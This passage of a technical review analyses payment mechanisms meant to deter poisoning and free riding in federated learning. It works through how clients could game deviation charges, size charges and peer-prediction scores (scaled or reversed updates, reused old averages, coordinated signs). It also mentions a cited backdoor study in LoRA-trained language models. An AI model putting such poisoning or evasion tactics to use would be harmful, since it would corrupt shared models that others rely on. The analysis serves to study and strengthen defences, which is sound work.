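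Whoever is right, the dispute affected the value of the rewards. Gaspar (2026), who declares a financial interest in the network, reports in *State of Bittensor* that Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. Suppose a client earns tokens worth 10 per round and spends 7 on computing. If the tokens lose 40% of their value, its profit of 3 becomes a loss of 1. A payment rule can therefore stop being individually rational within a day, even though the rule hasn't changed.

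Gauntlet no longer runs on its original subnet. Steeves relaunched the subnet within days as Teutonic, with a new payment rule. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), an enthusiastic article in TAO Daily, describes the rule. Participants submit whole models, validators test them on 10,000 samples, and the participant whose model has the lowest loss receives all the subnet's payments until another model beats it. Steeves argued that the old mechanism forced everyone to use the same hardware and left too little room for new ideas. By the time of the article, the lead had changed 11 times in 372 evaluations, and the model being trained had about one billion parameters.

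Under the new rule, a copy of the leading model earns nothing because it can only tie. Most poisoned models earn nothing either, and they never replace the leader. But nearly all honest work goes unpaid too. If ten equally good participants each spend 2 on training and only one can win, the prize must be worth more than 20 for joining to be individually rational. A participant that can beat the leader by a wide margin can also still hide harm in its model, giving up part of that margin and collecting the whole prize.

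## Charging clients whose updates deviate from the others

Commey and colleagues' mechanism and Gauntlet both require the server to have data for testing updates. A server without such data can still compare the updates with one another and charge clients whose updates deviate from the others.

### Firms that gain from their rivals' errors

In Dorner and colleagues' simplest setting, N competing firms estimate the same average, such as what customers in a market spend per month. Each firm sends the average of its own data, and the server returns the average of the N messages. A firm's payoff is

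(mean squared error of its rivals' estimates) − λ × (squared error of its own estimate),

where λ is the weight the firm gives to its own accuracy.

Suppose each of ten firms would have an expected squared error of 1 if it relied on its own data. If all are honest, the shared average has an error of 0.1. Now one firm adds random noise with a variance of 100 to its message. The noise is divided by ten in the average, so it raises the other firms' error by 100/10² = 1, to 1.1. The firm that added the noise can subtract it and keep its error of 0.1.

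The firm's rivals can defend themselves by mixing the server's average with their own data. The best mix here puts 53% of the weight on their own data and lowers their error to 0.57. For any finite amount of noise, the best mix gives the server's average some weight, because the average still contains some information. More noise therefore harms the rivals more, and the firm loses nothing by adding it. Whatever finite amount a firm adds, it would gain by adding more, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every firm's distortion is finite.

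This result depends on firms being able to distort without limit. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues consider firms that can add only a limited amount of noise and no other distortion. Every firm then adds the maximum. In the example, a limit of 1 on the variance leaves each firm with an error of 0.18, and a limit of 9 leaves it with 0.53. Both errors are lower than a firm would get working alone, so a server that rejected extreme messages could preserve some of the benefit without any payments.

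### The charge and its redistribution

Let m_i be client i's message and m̄ the average of all N messages. The server charges client i

K‖m_i − m̄‖²,

the squared distance between its message and the average, multiplied by the penalty weight K. It then divides each client's charge equally among the other N − 1 clients. Client i's net charge is therefore

K‖m_i − m̄‖² − (K/(N − 1)) × (sum of ‖m_j − m̄‖² over all other clients j).

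In the three-client example from the start, the clients sent 1.0, 1.2 and −5.2, and the average was −1.0. With K = 1, the third client pays 17.64 and gets back half of the others' charges, 4.42, so its net charge is 13.22. The first client receives a net 7.24 and the second a net 5.98. If the third client had honestly sent 1.1, it would have received 0.01.

The net charges sum to zero whatever updates the clients send, so the mechanism is budget-balanced. The server gains nothing by overcharging anyone, unlike a server that keeps forfeited deposits.

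### How large the penalty weight must be

Suppose the other clients are honest and one client adds a distortion with an expected squared size of s². The distortion can be random noise or a fixed shift. It has three effects on the client's payoff:

- The average moves by 1/N of the distortion, which raises the other clients' squared error, and the client's payoff, by s²/N².
- The client's message moves away from the average by (N − 1)/N of the distortion, which raises its own charge by K(N − 1)²s²/N².
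- The average moves away from the other clients' messages too, so their charges rise, and the client's share of those charges grows by Ks²/N².

Honesty is better if the extra charge exceeds the two gains:

K(N − 1)² > 1 + K, or K > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

With ten clients, K must exceed 1/80 = 0.0125. At K = 0.025, noise with a variance of 100 still brings the firm in the example a gain of 1 but raises its net charge by 2. With three clients the threshold is 1/3, and with a hundred it is about 0.0001. With two clients no value of K works, because both are always equally far from their average, so their charges cancel.

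The threshold doesn't depend on s, so the same weight deters both small and large distortions. Unlike in the earlier example of an attack of variable strength, a finite weight is enough here because the gain and the charge both grow with the square of the distortion.

The calculation assumes that a unit of the rivals' squared error is worth one unit of money to the client. If it is worth $1 million, K must be above $12,500. The server needs an upper limit on that value, just as it needs one on an attacker's outside gain G.

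For random noise, honesty is the best choice whatever the other clients do. For a fixed shift, it is the best choice only if the others don't shift their messages. Suppose nine of the ten clients add the same shift b and, apart from correcting for their own shift, trust the server's average. With K = 0.025, the tenth client's best reply is to shift by 10b. Shifting even slightly further than the others does noticeable damage because it adds to an existing error, while the charge for the small extra shift is tiny. A larger K reduces the extra shift but never removes it. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria exist, but expect clients to have trouble coordinating on one because honesty is the obvious choice. A coalition large enough to move the average would also lower its own members' charges.

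The theorem also assumes that clients know nothing about the true average beyond what they learn from their own data. In training with many rounds, however, every client can work out the previous round's average update from the change in the model. A client could skip training and send that old average again. If the true gradient has hardly changed, the old average is closer to the new one than a typical honest update is. With ten clients and the errors used above, the free rider would receive about 0.72K per round, whereas an honest client expects a net charge of zero.

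### Joining despite the charge

An honest client expects to receive as much as it pays, so the charges don't affect its decision to join if it cares only about its average payoff. In the example, joining reduces a firm's own error from 1 to 0.1, which is worth 0.9λ to it. Joining also reduces its rivals' error from 0.111 to 0.1, which is a loss of 0.011 to the firm. The firm therefore gains by joining if 0.9λ > 0.011, or λ > 0.012.

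Dorner and colleagues state a stricter condition, λ > N/(N − 1)², which is 0.12 for ten firms. Their proof drops a small positive term, and keeping it gives λ > 1/(N − 1)², the 0.012 above. Under either condition, a firm with even a modest interest in its own accuracy will join if there are at least three firms and the others are honest.

This is ex ante individual rationality, because the firms in the model can't predict whether their data will be unusual. A firm whose average is three standard deviations from the truth would expect a net charge of about 0.16 at K = 0.025, which is small next to the 0.89 it gains by joining when λ = 1. But firms that know their data are unusual may stay away, so Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping K as low as possible and charging only firms, not individuals.

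### A version without money and a missing assumption

Where clients can't pay each other, the server can punish a client whose message is far from the average by sending it a less accurate estimate. It sends each client i the average plus random noise with variance K‖m_i − m̄‖². The required weight K is now 1/(λ(N − 1)² − 1), which is again 1/80 for ten clients with λ = 1. Honest clients also receive some noise, because their messages never match the average exactly. At K = 0.025, their error is 0.12 instead of 0.1.

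Dorner and colleagues presented this work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Earlier versions of the paper wrongly claimed that honesty was an equilibrium here for clients who could rely on their own data as much as they liked. The error was found during an attempt to use a large language model to formalise the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The noise hurts only a client that uses the server's estimate. A firm that ignores the estimate and relies entirely on its own data has an error of 1, however much noise it adds to its own message. With ten firms, λ = 1 and K = 0.025, the firm loses 0.88 by ignoring the server. Noise with a variance above about 90 harms its rivals by more than that, and the harm has no upper limit.

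The corrected theorem therefore assumes that every client puts less than a certain weight on its own data. The server can relax this limit by raising K, but honest clients then get worse estimates. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten clients with λ = 1.

| K | Limit on the weight of a client's own data | Honest client's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 31% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |
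| 10 | 99% | 0.92 |

At K = 10, the theorem covers almost every client, but sharing data is hardly better than working alone. Dorner and colleagues suggest the assumption holds for clients committed to improving their own estimate at least a little. This is plausible for a firm that joined to get a better model, but not for one that joined to harm its rivals.

In Chen and colleagues' mechanism, joining is individually rational because clients can ignore the server's answer. But clients that gain from each other's errors can also escape punishment by ignoring it. The version with money doesn't have this problem, because a client owes the charge whether or not it uses the model.

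### From one average to many rounds of training

Dorner and colleagues extend the charge to gradient descent, in which clients send a gradient in each round and the server moves the model a small step against the average gradient. The server charges for deviation in every round and redistributes the charges as before. The theorem limits the noise that a rational client adds to its gradient in round t:

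standard deviation of the noise ≤ A/K_t,

where K_t is the penalty weight in that round. The constant A is larger if the client's payoff is more sensitive to the final model and smaller if training has more rounds. The limit holds whatever the other clients do, and the server can make it as low as it likes by raising K_t. If all clients stay within it, the model improves about as fast as it would with honest clients.

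The theorem doesn't show that clients will be completely honest. It assumes only that a small change in the final losses changes the client's payoff by a proportionally small amount. The gain from a small distortion may then be proportional to its size, while the charge grows with the square of its size. A small enough distortion could therefore still be profitable, as in the earlier example of an attack that no finite penalty could fully deter.

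The guarantee also needs strong assumptions:

- The loss must be strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not.
- All clients must draw fresh data from the same source in every round.
- They must fix their noise levels before training starts.
- They can add only random noise with an average of zero.

The restriction to random noise excludes much of what people usually mean by data poisoning. A client that flips labels pushes the model in a consistent direction, and such pushes add up over the rounds instead of cancelling out. If the other clients' honest updates agree, the client can also pay less by splitting a large push into smaller ones, since ten pushes of one-tenth the size incur a tenth of the total charge. Dorner and colleagues argue that a server could cancel a fixed push by shifting the model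 back, but it would have to know the push's direction and size.

### Experiments with handwriting and tweets

Dorner and colleagues tested whether the charge works for neural networks using FeMNIST, a set of 817,851 handwritten letters and digits from 3,597 writers, each of whom was a client. In each of 10,650 rounds, the server picked three writers at random and averaged their gradients, so each writer took part about nine times. A third of the writers added random noise to their gradients. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the sentiment of tweets.

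A client's payoff was the final model's loss on test data minus the client's net charges. These clients therefore wanted to damage the model and gained nothing from a good one. They didn't adapt their behaviour during training. The researchers trained the model ten times at each noise level and calculated which level would have given the highest payoff under different penalty weights.

| | Handwriting | Tweets |
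|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in loss from noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Highest penalty weight tested | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| What 90% of honest clients paid at most, at that weight | 0.006 | 0.034 |

Without charges, adding noise was profitable on both datasets. With a large enough weight, the best choice was to add almost none. On the handwriting data, a weight of 0.00005 was enough to make noise at level 9 unprofitable.

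If a client valued a rise of 1 in the loss at $1 million, noise at level 9 would be worth $42,000 to it on the handwriting data, and nine out of ten honest clients would pay less than $6,000 over the whole run. On the tweets, the damage would be worth $79,000, and one honest client in ten would face considerable charges of $34,000 or more.

The experiment probably overstates the weight needed to deter a client acting alone. About 1,200 writers added noise together, and each one's payoff included the damage done by the whole group but only its own charges. A single writer who takes part in nine rounds out of 10,650 would do much less damage for the same charge. Results at the highest noise levels are less certain because some runs above level 6 broke down numerically.

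Dorner and colleagues also repeated the handwriting experiment using the median of each parameter instead of the average. A given level of noise then did less damage, but clients could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so adding noise was still profitable without charges. Charging for distance from the median made it unprofitable again. However, this was a hard test for the median, which can withstand only one bad value in three. With three writers per round and a third of all writers adding noise, at least two of the three were noisy in about 26% of rounds.

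### Clients that pull the model towards their own data

Chakarov and colleagues study clients that want the model to fit their own data and do not compete with one another. In their example, four clients train a model with a single parameter x, and the server minimises the average of their losses.

If all four are honest, their gradients are 2x, 2(x − 1), 6(x − 2) and 2(x − 0.5). These add up to 12x − 15, so training settles at x = 5/4. Client 1 would prefer x = 0. If it triples its gradient to 6x, the sum becomes 16x − 15 and training settles at x = 15/16.

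| Client | Loss | At x = 5/4 | At x = 15/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (x − 1)² + 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3(x − 2)² + 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | (x − 0.5)² + 3 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Clients 2 and 4 also gain, because client 1 happens to pull the model in their direction, but client 3 loses more than the other three gain together. Client 1 would do even better with a larger multiple, since x approaches 0 as the multiple grows. Client 3 can retaliate by also tripling its gradient, which raises x to 1.39, further from client 1's ideal than when everyone was honest.

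### A charge on the size of an update

To discourage such scaling, Chakarov and colleagues charge each client for the squared size of its update, minus the average squared size of the others':

K‖m_i‖² − (K/(N − 1)) × (sum of ‖m_j‖² over all other clients j).

These charges also sum to zero. They depend only on the magnitude of an update, so honest clients whose updates point in different directions don't pay more, as long as their updates are equally large.

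At x = 5/4, the honest gradients are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Client 1 receives 1.33K if it is honest but pays 48.67K in that round if it triples its gradient. Client 3 pays 17.33K even though it is honest, because its loss is steeper and the model is far from its ideal. It would pay this in every further round, since its gradient doesn't shrink once the model has settled.

Suppose training continues for 100 rounds after the model has settled. To stop client 1 from scaling up its gradient even slightly, K must be about 0.0007. Client 3 then pays about 1.25 in total despite being honest, not much less than the 1.70 it would lose if client 1 tripled its gradient. Chakarov and colleagues prove nothing about individual rationality, so a client in this position might prefer not to participate.

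Like the extension by Dorner and colleagues, their main theorem requires strongly convex losses, but it allows clients' data to differ. If the other clients are truthful, the root-mean-square distortion in a client's best response is at most ε in each round. The protocol is also approximately Bayesian incentive-compatible, since the most a client can expect to gain by being untruthful when the others are truthful is bounded by an amount proportional to ε/N.

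The penalty weight needed for this guarantee is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the permitted distortion doubles the weight. The weight can also become very large because the proof allows for the possibility that the effect of an early distortion grows over the rest of the run. When the model moves in small steps, this allowance multiplies the weight by about 1.4 for every remaining round, or by about 10¹⁵ with 100 rounds to go. Chakarov and colleagues use a small constant weight in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't explain why the charge works there.

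A second theorem limits what an approximately truthful client can pay in total. The limit rises as clients differ more in the size of their expected gradients and in how noisy their gradients are. For a fixed number of rounds and fixed differences, it falls in proportion to 1/N. But the limit in the paper seems too low, because inserting the required penalty weight into the proof gives a limit 1/ε times as large. A server that demands more exact honesty must therefore accept larger payments from honest clients whose data are unusual, a trade-off missing from the printed formula.

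### Experiments with scaled updates

Chakarov and colleagues tested the charge on the handwriting and tweet data and on a third task, predicting the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays. They combined the thousands of writers, users and roles in the plays into three large clients. One client multiplied its gradients by a fixed number between 1 and 3, and the other two were honest.

Without a charge, a client clearly gained by scaling up its updates on the handwriting and Shakespeare data but gained almost nothing on the tweets. With penalty weights of up to 0.0001 for the handwriting and 0.0002 for Shakespeare, the client did worse the more it scaled. The charge also worked when clients trained for several steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging, and when the server used the median, which reduced the gain from scaling even without payments.

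These experiments support using the charge against the distortion it was designed for. Each client held about a third of the data, so a cheating client had far more influence than it would have among thousands. The paper doesn't report what honest clients paid, which would be especially useful to know because, in theory, they pay more when their data differ.

### Poisoned updates that are small

The theorem of Chakarov and colleagues covers clients that scale their gradients up, add noise, or change the direction of an update in ways that still push at least as hard along the honest gradient. An attacker does not have to do any of these. The table compares the tenth client's net charge under the two charging rules, with K = 1, when the other nine clients honestly send an update of 1.

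| Tenth client sends | Charge on distance from the average | Charge on size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tripled) | 3.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 (halved) | 0.2 | −0.75 |
| 0 (no change to the model) | 0.8 | −1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 3.2 | 0 |

A charge based on update size pays the tenth client for doing nothing, at the expense of the nine that trained. It also rewards clients for scaling down their updates, which can benefit them even without the charge. In an appendix on estimating averages, Chakarov and colleagues show that clients with poor data do best by shrinking their messages and relying more on the other clients, but the main theorem excludes this choice.

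The reversed update reveals a gap in the theorem. The paper allows a client to multiply its gradient by any number whose absolute value is at least 1, which includes −1, but the proof works only for positive multiples. A client that only wants a model suited to its own data has no reason to reverse its gradient, but the theorem is also meant to cover other motives, including a wish to harm competitors. A client with that wish could reverse its gradient in the last round and push the model the wrong way while paying exactly what an honest client pays. If it did this in an earlier round, it might pay more later, because its gradients would grow as the model moved away from its data.

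Label flipping is harder to hide when a client flips all its labels. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an image's correct label a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally. The gradient for that image with respect to the model's ten output scores has a squared norm of about 0.011 if the image is labeled correctly and 1.79 if it is not. A client that flips all its labels late in training would therefore send a much larger update than an honest client and pay a much higher charge.

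But the client could multiply its update by 0.08 to bring it down to roughly the size of an honest update. A charge on distance from the average would not help much when the model has nearly settled, because the average update is then small and distance from it is almost the same as size. Either charge would limit the client's push in one round to about that of a single honest client, but the client could keep pushing in the same direction round after round.

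## Paying clients for informative agreement with their peers

A server without test data can also reward clients for agreeing with one another. But when two clients were paid for matching updates in the earlier example, both earned more by returning the current model than by training. Researchers in peer prediction, a field that began with product reviews and similar reports, look for payments that reward agreement only when it comes from real information.

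### Paying for a good prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction for settings where nobody can check a report against the truth. In its example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes a product still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking it. If a site paid her for matching the next buyer's report, she would say she liked it.

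Miller and colleagues pay her for how well her report predicts the other buyer's. The site knows the probabilities above, so it can work out that another buyer will report liking the product with probability 71% if she liked it and 54% if she didn't. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it had computed for the report the other buyer actually makes. If she disliked the product, she expects

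0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

from an honest report, and 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 from a false one. Honesty is her best choice as long as the other buyer is honest, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

The site can multiply these scores by a constant without changing which report is best. A large enough multiplier compensates for the effort of forming an opinion and can also outweigh any outside gain from lying up to a limit the designer chooses. Adding a fixed amount to every payment makes participation individually rational, even ex post.

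With at least three participants, Miller and colleagues can also balance the budget by charging each participant the score that another one earns. Participants who are equally well informed then expect a net payment of zero. In federated learning, clients would therefore not recover the cost of training unless they valued the model, and a client with noisier data than the others would expect to lose money.

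### Everyone giving the same answer

Suppose all buyers report liking the product, whatever they think of it. Each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A buyer who alone reported disliking it would score ln 0.54 = −0.62, so always reporting "liked" is an equilibrium. Economists call it an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information about the product, even though buyers score higher than they would by all being honest.

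Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof for the case where two participants each give one of two answers to a single question. It shows that any payment rule that uses only their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

The solution is to ask several questions. Suppose two clients report whether each of several model parameters should go up or down. For any one parameter, honest clients both report "up" with probability 0.4, both report "down" with probability 0.3, and disagree with probability 0.3. If the server pays each client 1 per match, honest clients expect to earn 0.7 per parameter. If both always report "up", they each earn 1 per parameter without training.

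Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 mechanism, which Shnayder and colleagues extend, subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. The server pays 1 if two clients' reports on the same parameter match. It then deducts 1 if one client's report on a second parameter matches the other client's report on a third. Clients don't know in advance which parameters the server will use for the payment and which for the deduction.

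| What the two clients do | Match on the same parameter | Match on different parameters | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always report "up" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always reports "up" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses its reports | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |
| Both reverse their reports | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |

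Always reporting "up" is no longer profitable, but it is still an equilibrium. If the other client always reports "up", an honest client scores zero but still pays for its training. The server must also pay enough per point to cover the cost of training. If training costs 2, honest work is worthwhile only if the server pays more than 2/0.195 ≈ 10.3 per point.

### When different answers go together

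Rewarding exact matches can encourage dishonest reports when there are more than two possible answers. If graders who would give an essay a 4 are often paired with graders who would give it a 5, both can increase their reward by reporting 5 whether they think the essay deserves a 4 or a 5. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online teaching platform do not meet the condition that rules this out.

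Their correlated agreement mechanism rewards any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict. For answers a and b, let

Δ(a, b) = P(a and b on the same task) − P(a) × P(b).

The server scores a pair of reports 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the score of a pair from different tasks, as before. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategies earn more than honest reporting by both participants, and that any strategy that ignores the participant's own information earns strictly less. This property, which they call informed truthfulness, allows ties, so a participant might lose nothing by reporting a 4 as a 5.

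The designer must know which pairs have a positive Δ or estimate them from the reports. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) had already applied correlated agreement to federated learning, where the estimate can go wrong. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one client honestly reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and another reverses every answer. A server that estimates Δ from these two clients' reports gets a positive Δ for opposite answers, so it gives the reversed reports the full score of 0.5. If the server had known in advance which pairs have a positive Δ, the score would have been −0.5. The weakness therefore comes from estimating Δ separately for each pair of clients and doesn't affect correlated agreement with a known Δ.

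### From updates to signs

Witt and colleagues go back to rewarding exact matches instead of estimating Δ. In the main version of their mechanism, the server reduces each client's update to a list of signs, so (0.03, −0.20, 0.01) becomes (+, −, +). Each parameter counts as one task. In another version, clients report labels for a shared set of public images.

For each client i, the server picks some peers j and some parameters k, and calculates

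score of i = average over j and k of [match(i, j on k) − match(i on k′, j on k″)],

where match is 1 if the two signs are equal and 0 if not, and k′ and k″ are different, randomly chosen parameters.

"Knowledge-free" means the server needs neither test data nor an estimate of Δ. It can pay a client after comparing it with a few others, so computation grows linearly, not quadratically, with the number of clients. But the mechanism assumes the categorical-world condition instead, under which Δ is positive for equal answers and negative for different ones. Shnayder and colleagues' paper contains the same scoring rule and condition, so the new contribution is mainly applying them to updates.

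With only two signs, the condition is mild, since it holds if every client's signs are right more often than wrong. Witt and colleagues tested the condition with five clients whose handwritten digits differed greatly in their mix of classes. It held for every pair, but honest clients scored only 0.039. If training costs 2, the server would have to pay at least 51 per point to make joining worthwhile. Two clients with no classes in common would score about zero even if they trained honestly.

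### What the proof covers

Witt and colleagues prove that, under the categorical-world condition, two clients earn the most when both report honestly. They can earn as much otherwise only if both relabel their answers in the same way, for example by reversing every sign. A client that deviates alone therefore earns less, so honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium and one of the most profitable ones. It isn't a dominant strategy, because a client whose peers all reverse their signs does best by reversing its own.

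A second result concerns clients that reverse their answers while the rest stay honest. Let λ be the share that reverse and α the probability that an honest sign is wrong. If both signs are equally common, an honest client expects a score of

(1 − 2λ) × (½ − 2α(1 − α)),

which is positive only if honest clients are in the majority. With α = 0.1, it falls from 0.32 with no attackers to 0.064 with 40% attackers. Honest clients then still score more than attackers, but they may no longer cover their costs. The theorem doesn't address individual rationality.

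The proofs also rely on assumptions that suit surveys better than neural networks:

- Clients care only about payment and effort, so an attacker's outside gain G is zero.
- All tasks are alike, and a client learns nothing about one without doing the work.
- Each client applies the same reporting rule to every task.

With two possible signs, a client that applies the same rule to every parameter can report honestly, reverse every sign, always report plus, always report minus, or randomise among these. The theorem does not cover an attacker that reverses the signs of only the parameters it cares about.

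The assumption that tasks are alike also matters for free riders. A client could skip training and report the signs of the previous round's average update, much as it could reuse that update under Dorner and colleagues' charge. Suppose an honest client's signs are right 75% of the time, so it scores 0.125 against another honest client. If the old average still has the right sign for 90% of parameters, the free rider scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.2. It earns more than an honest client and has no training costs, so raising the payment per point only makes copying more attractive.

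### Tests on language models

Witt and colleagues tested the scores on language models with seven to eight billion parameters in four domains: general language tasks, finance, medicine and computer code. Clients trained only small add-on components called adapters. Each domain had 20 clients, except code, which had 10. Two clients took part in each of ten rounds, and all clients had the same amount and mix of data. The signs met the categorical-world condition in every domain and round.

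The researchers then scored altered updates against an honest client's update from the same round. The last column below is calculated from the payment formula, assuming plus and minus signs are about equally common.

| Update | Reported score | Score the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.21 to 0.45 | |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 |
| 75% honest, the rest random | About 50% of the honest score | 75% |
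| 50% honest, the rest random | About 25% of the honest score | 50% |
| 25% honest, the rest random | Close to 0 | 25% of the honest score |
| All signs reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 | −0.21 to −0.45 |
| Client's own update from two to five rounds earlier | Lower with each round of delay | |
| Client's own first update, repeated | Lower than any of the delayed updates | |

Honest updates scored highest in all four domains, but some of the other figures don't fit the formula. Reversing every sign should earn exactly the negative of the honest score, as it did in the experiment on handwritten digits. The scores for partly random updates are also too low. They are close to the squares of the honest shares (56%, 25% and 6%), as one would expect if both updates in each comparison had been partly random. The paper says the other client was honest, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear.

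Witt and colleagues conclude that rational clients have no reason to manipulate their updates, because no alternative scored higher than honesty. But they overlook the cost of training, which a client can avoid by resending an old update. Suppose the server pays 10 per point, honest training costs 2 and scores 0.3, and resending an old update costs nothing and scores 0.2. The honest client makes a profit of 1, and the client that resends its old update makes 2. The server would have to pay more than 20 per point to make honest training more profitable.

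As in Commey and colleagues' experiment, the simulated clients didn't respond to payments, so the tests show how the rule ranks updates but not whether it changes behaviour. None of the altered updates came from training on corrupted data. Two clients per round are also too few for an honest majority to protect anyone. Both get the same score, so if one reverses the signs of its update, the honest one is penalised equally.

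### Attacks that change few signs

Witt and colleagues didn't test a targeted attack, but their formula can be used to estimate roughly how much one would lower a client's score. A client that reverses a fraction z of its signs keeps a fraction 1 − 2z of its honest score, provided those parameters are as predictable as the rest. Reversing 1% of the signs lowers a score of 0.3 to 0.294.

At 100 per point, the attacker would lose 0.6 out of a payment of 30. If the damage were worth 5 to the attacker, the server would have to pay at least 833 per point to deter it, or 250 to each honest client in every round. The server could recover most of that by charging a fixed fee for joining, which would work much like a deposit. An attacker could also reduce its loss by targeting parameters on which honest clients hardly agree.

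A poisoning client may not need to change any signs, because the server scores the signs but averages the full updates. If a client sends (30, −0.20, 0.01) instead of (0.03, −0.20, 0.01), its signs and payment stay the same, but its contribution to the first parameter is a thousand times as large. Any outside gain from this attack makes it more profitable than honest work, whatever the server pays per point.

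The server could close this gap by using only the signs to change the model, or by adding a charge on distance from the average update. An attacker could then only reverse signs or make moderate changes in size.

### Whether people choose the honest equilibrium

Most of the evidence on how people respond to peer prediction comes from outside federated learning. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a large online experiment in 2014. Players in groups of three or four each secretly received a sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears, and reported which it was. The groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of earlier reports, but players couldn't talk to each other.

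In one version, each player's payment depended on one other player's report. A player got $1.50 if both reported M&M's, $1.20 if both reported gummy bears and at most $0.30 otherwise. If everyone had reported honestly, players would have earned $0.91 on average. The share of groups in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% ended up at the honest equilibrium. When both kinds of match paid $1.50, 36% of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

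Gao and colleagues then tried to make uninformative answers less attractive. In one four-player version, players earned $0.15 each if they all gave the same report, and an average of $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on identical reports, but none reached the honest equilibrium. By contrast, two thirds of people who played alone for a flat $0.90 per round were honest throughout.

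These results don't transfer directly to correlated agreement. In the four-player version, a group could earn an average of $1.15 if three reported M&M's and one reported gummy bears, so honesty was not the most profitable pattern. Gao and colleagues also point out that honesty took their players almost no effort. Under a flat payment, a client that has to train a model before reporting would have a strong reason to skip the training.

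Later evidence is mixed. Shnayder and colleagues mention another 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, although participants had many possible answers, which made coordination harder. They also cite simulations of learning in which honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) found that an online polling platform using peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, but this doesn't show how participants chose their answers.

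Participants can also exploit correlated agreement when they all see something other than what the designer wants them to report. In the sign-based mechanism, clients could agree on a random number and use it to generate the same list of plus and minus signs. Their signs would always match on the same parameter and half the time on different ones, so each client would score 0.5 without training. That is more than honest clients scored in any of the four language-model domains.

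The proof excludes this strategy by assuming that each client's report depends only on its own information. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth. For model updates, this would again require the server to have trusted data or do some training itself.

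## Attackers and attacks that payments do not reach

A server that sets its payments by the deterrence condition relies on four premises:

1. The attacker cares about money.
2. The attacker's outside gain G has an upper limit, and the server knows a safe figure for it.
3. Honest updates pass the server's test more often than poisoned ones.
4. The server can collect the penalty.

### Clients that money does not influence

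*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies systems, such as shared backup storage, in which no single organisation controls all the computers. It counts a computer as Byzantine if it is faulty, if an intruder has taken it over, or if its owner values harm for its own sake.

Payments have no effect on a client that isn't choosing to send bad updates. A hospital whose software has shifted its diagnosis codes keeps sending bad updates until somebody notices. If malware controls a phone, slashing the deposit punishes the phone's owner and costs the attacker nothing.

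An attacker may not need to control a client. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites recent work on language models in which poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data and were spread across benign clients. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to catch malicious clients did not detect it.

Payments do give a client with bad data a reason to look for the error, and they can limit how many attacks a saboteur can afford, even one who would pay almost anything to do damage. In the earlier example, G = 20, training costs 2, and 10% of poisoned updates pass. With a reward of 3.2 and a deposit of 20.4, a poisoner loses about 20 per update on average. A saboteur with 1,000 to spend can therefore afford about 50 attempts, of which about five will pass. Without a deposit, the reward has to be 23.5, and the saboteur makes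 an average profit of 0.35 per attempt, so its budget no longer limits how many attempts it can make.

### An outside gain the server cannot observe

When honest and poisoned work cost the same, the required payment gap between passing and failing is S = G/(q_h − q_p), which is proportional to the attacker's gain G. The table uses the same example with larger gains, 100 honest clients and q_h = 0.95.

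| G | S | Reward and deposit | Paid to honest clients per round, no deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.5 | 3.2 and 20.4 | 2,235 |
| 2,000 | 2,353 | 120 and 2,233 | 223,500 |
| 200,000 | 235,300 | 11,770 and 223,500 | 22.4 million |

With deposits, the server's net cost stays at 200 per round if tying up money is free, but few clients could afford the deposits in the last row. Without deposits, the server pays about 112 times G per round, because it doesn't know which client is the attacker and has to offer everyone the same reward. If the finished model is worth 1 million to the server and takes 50 rounds to train, the payments exceed the model's value once G exceeds 179.

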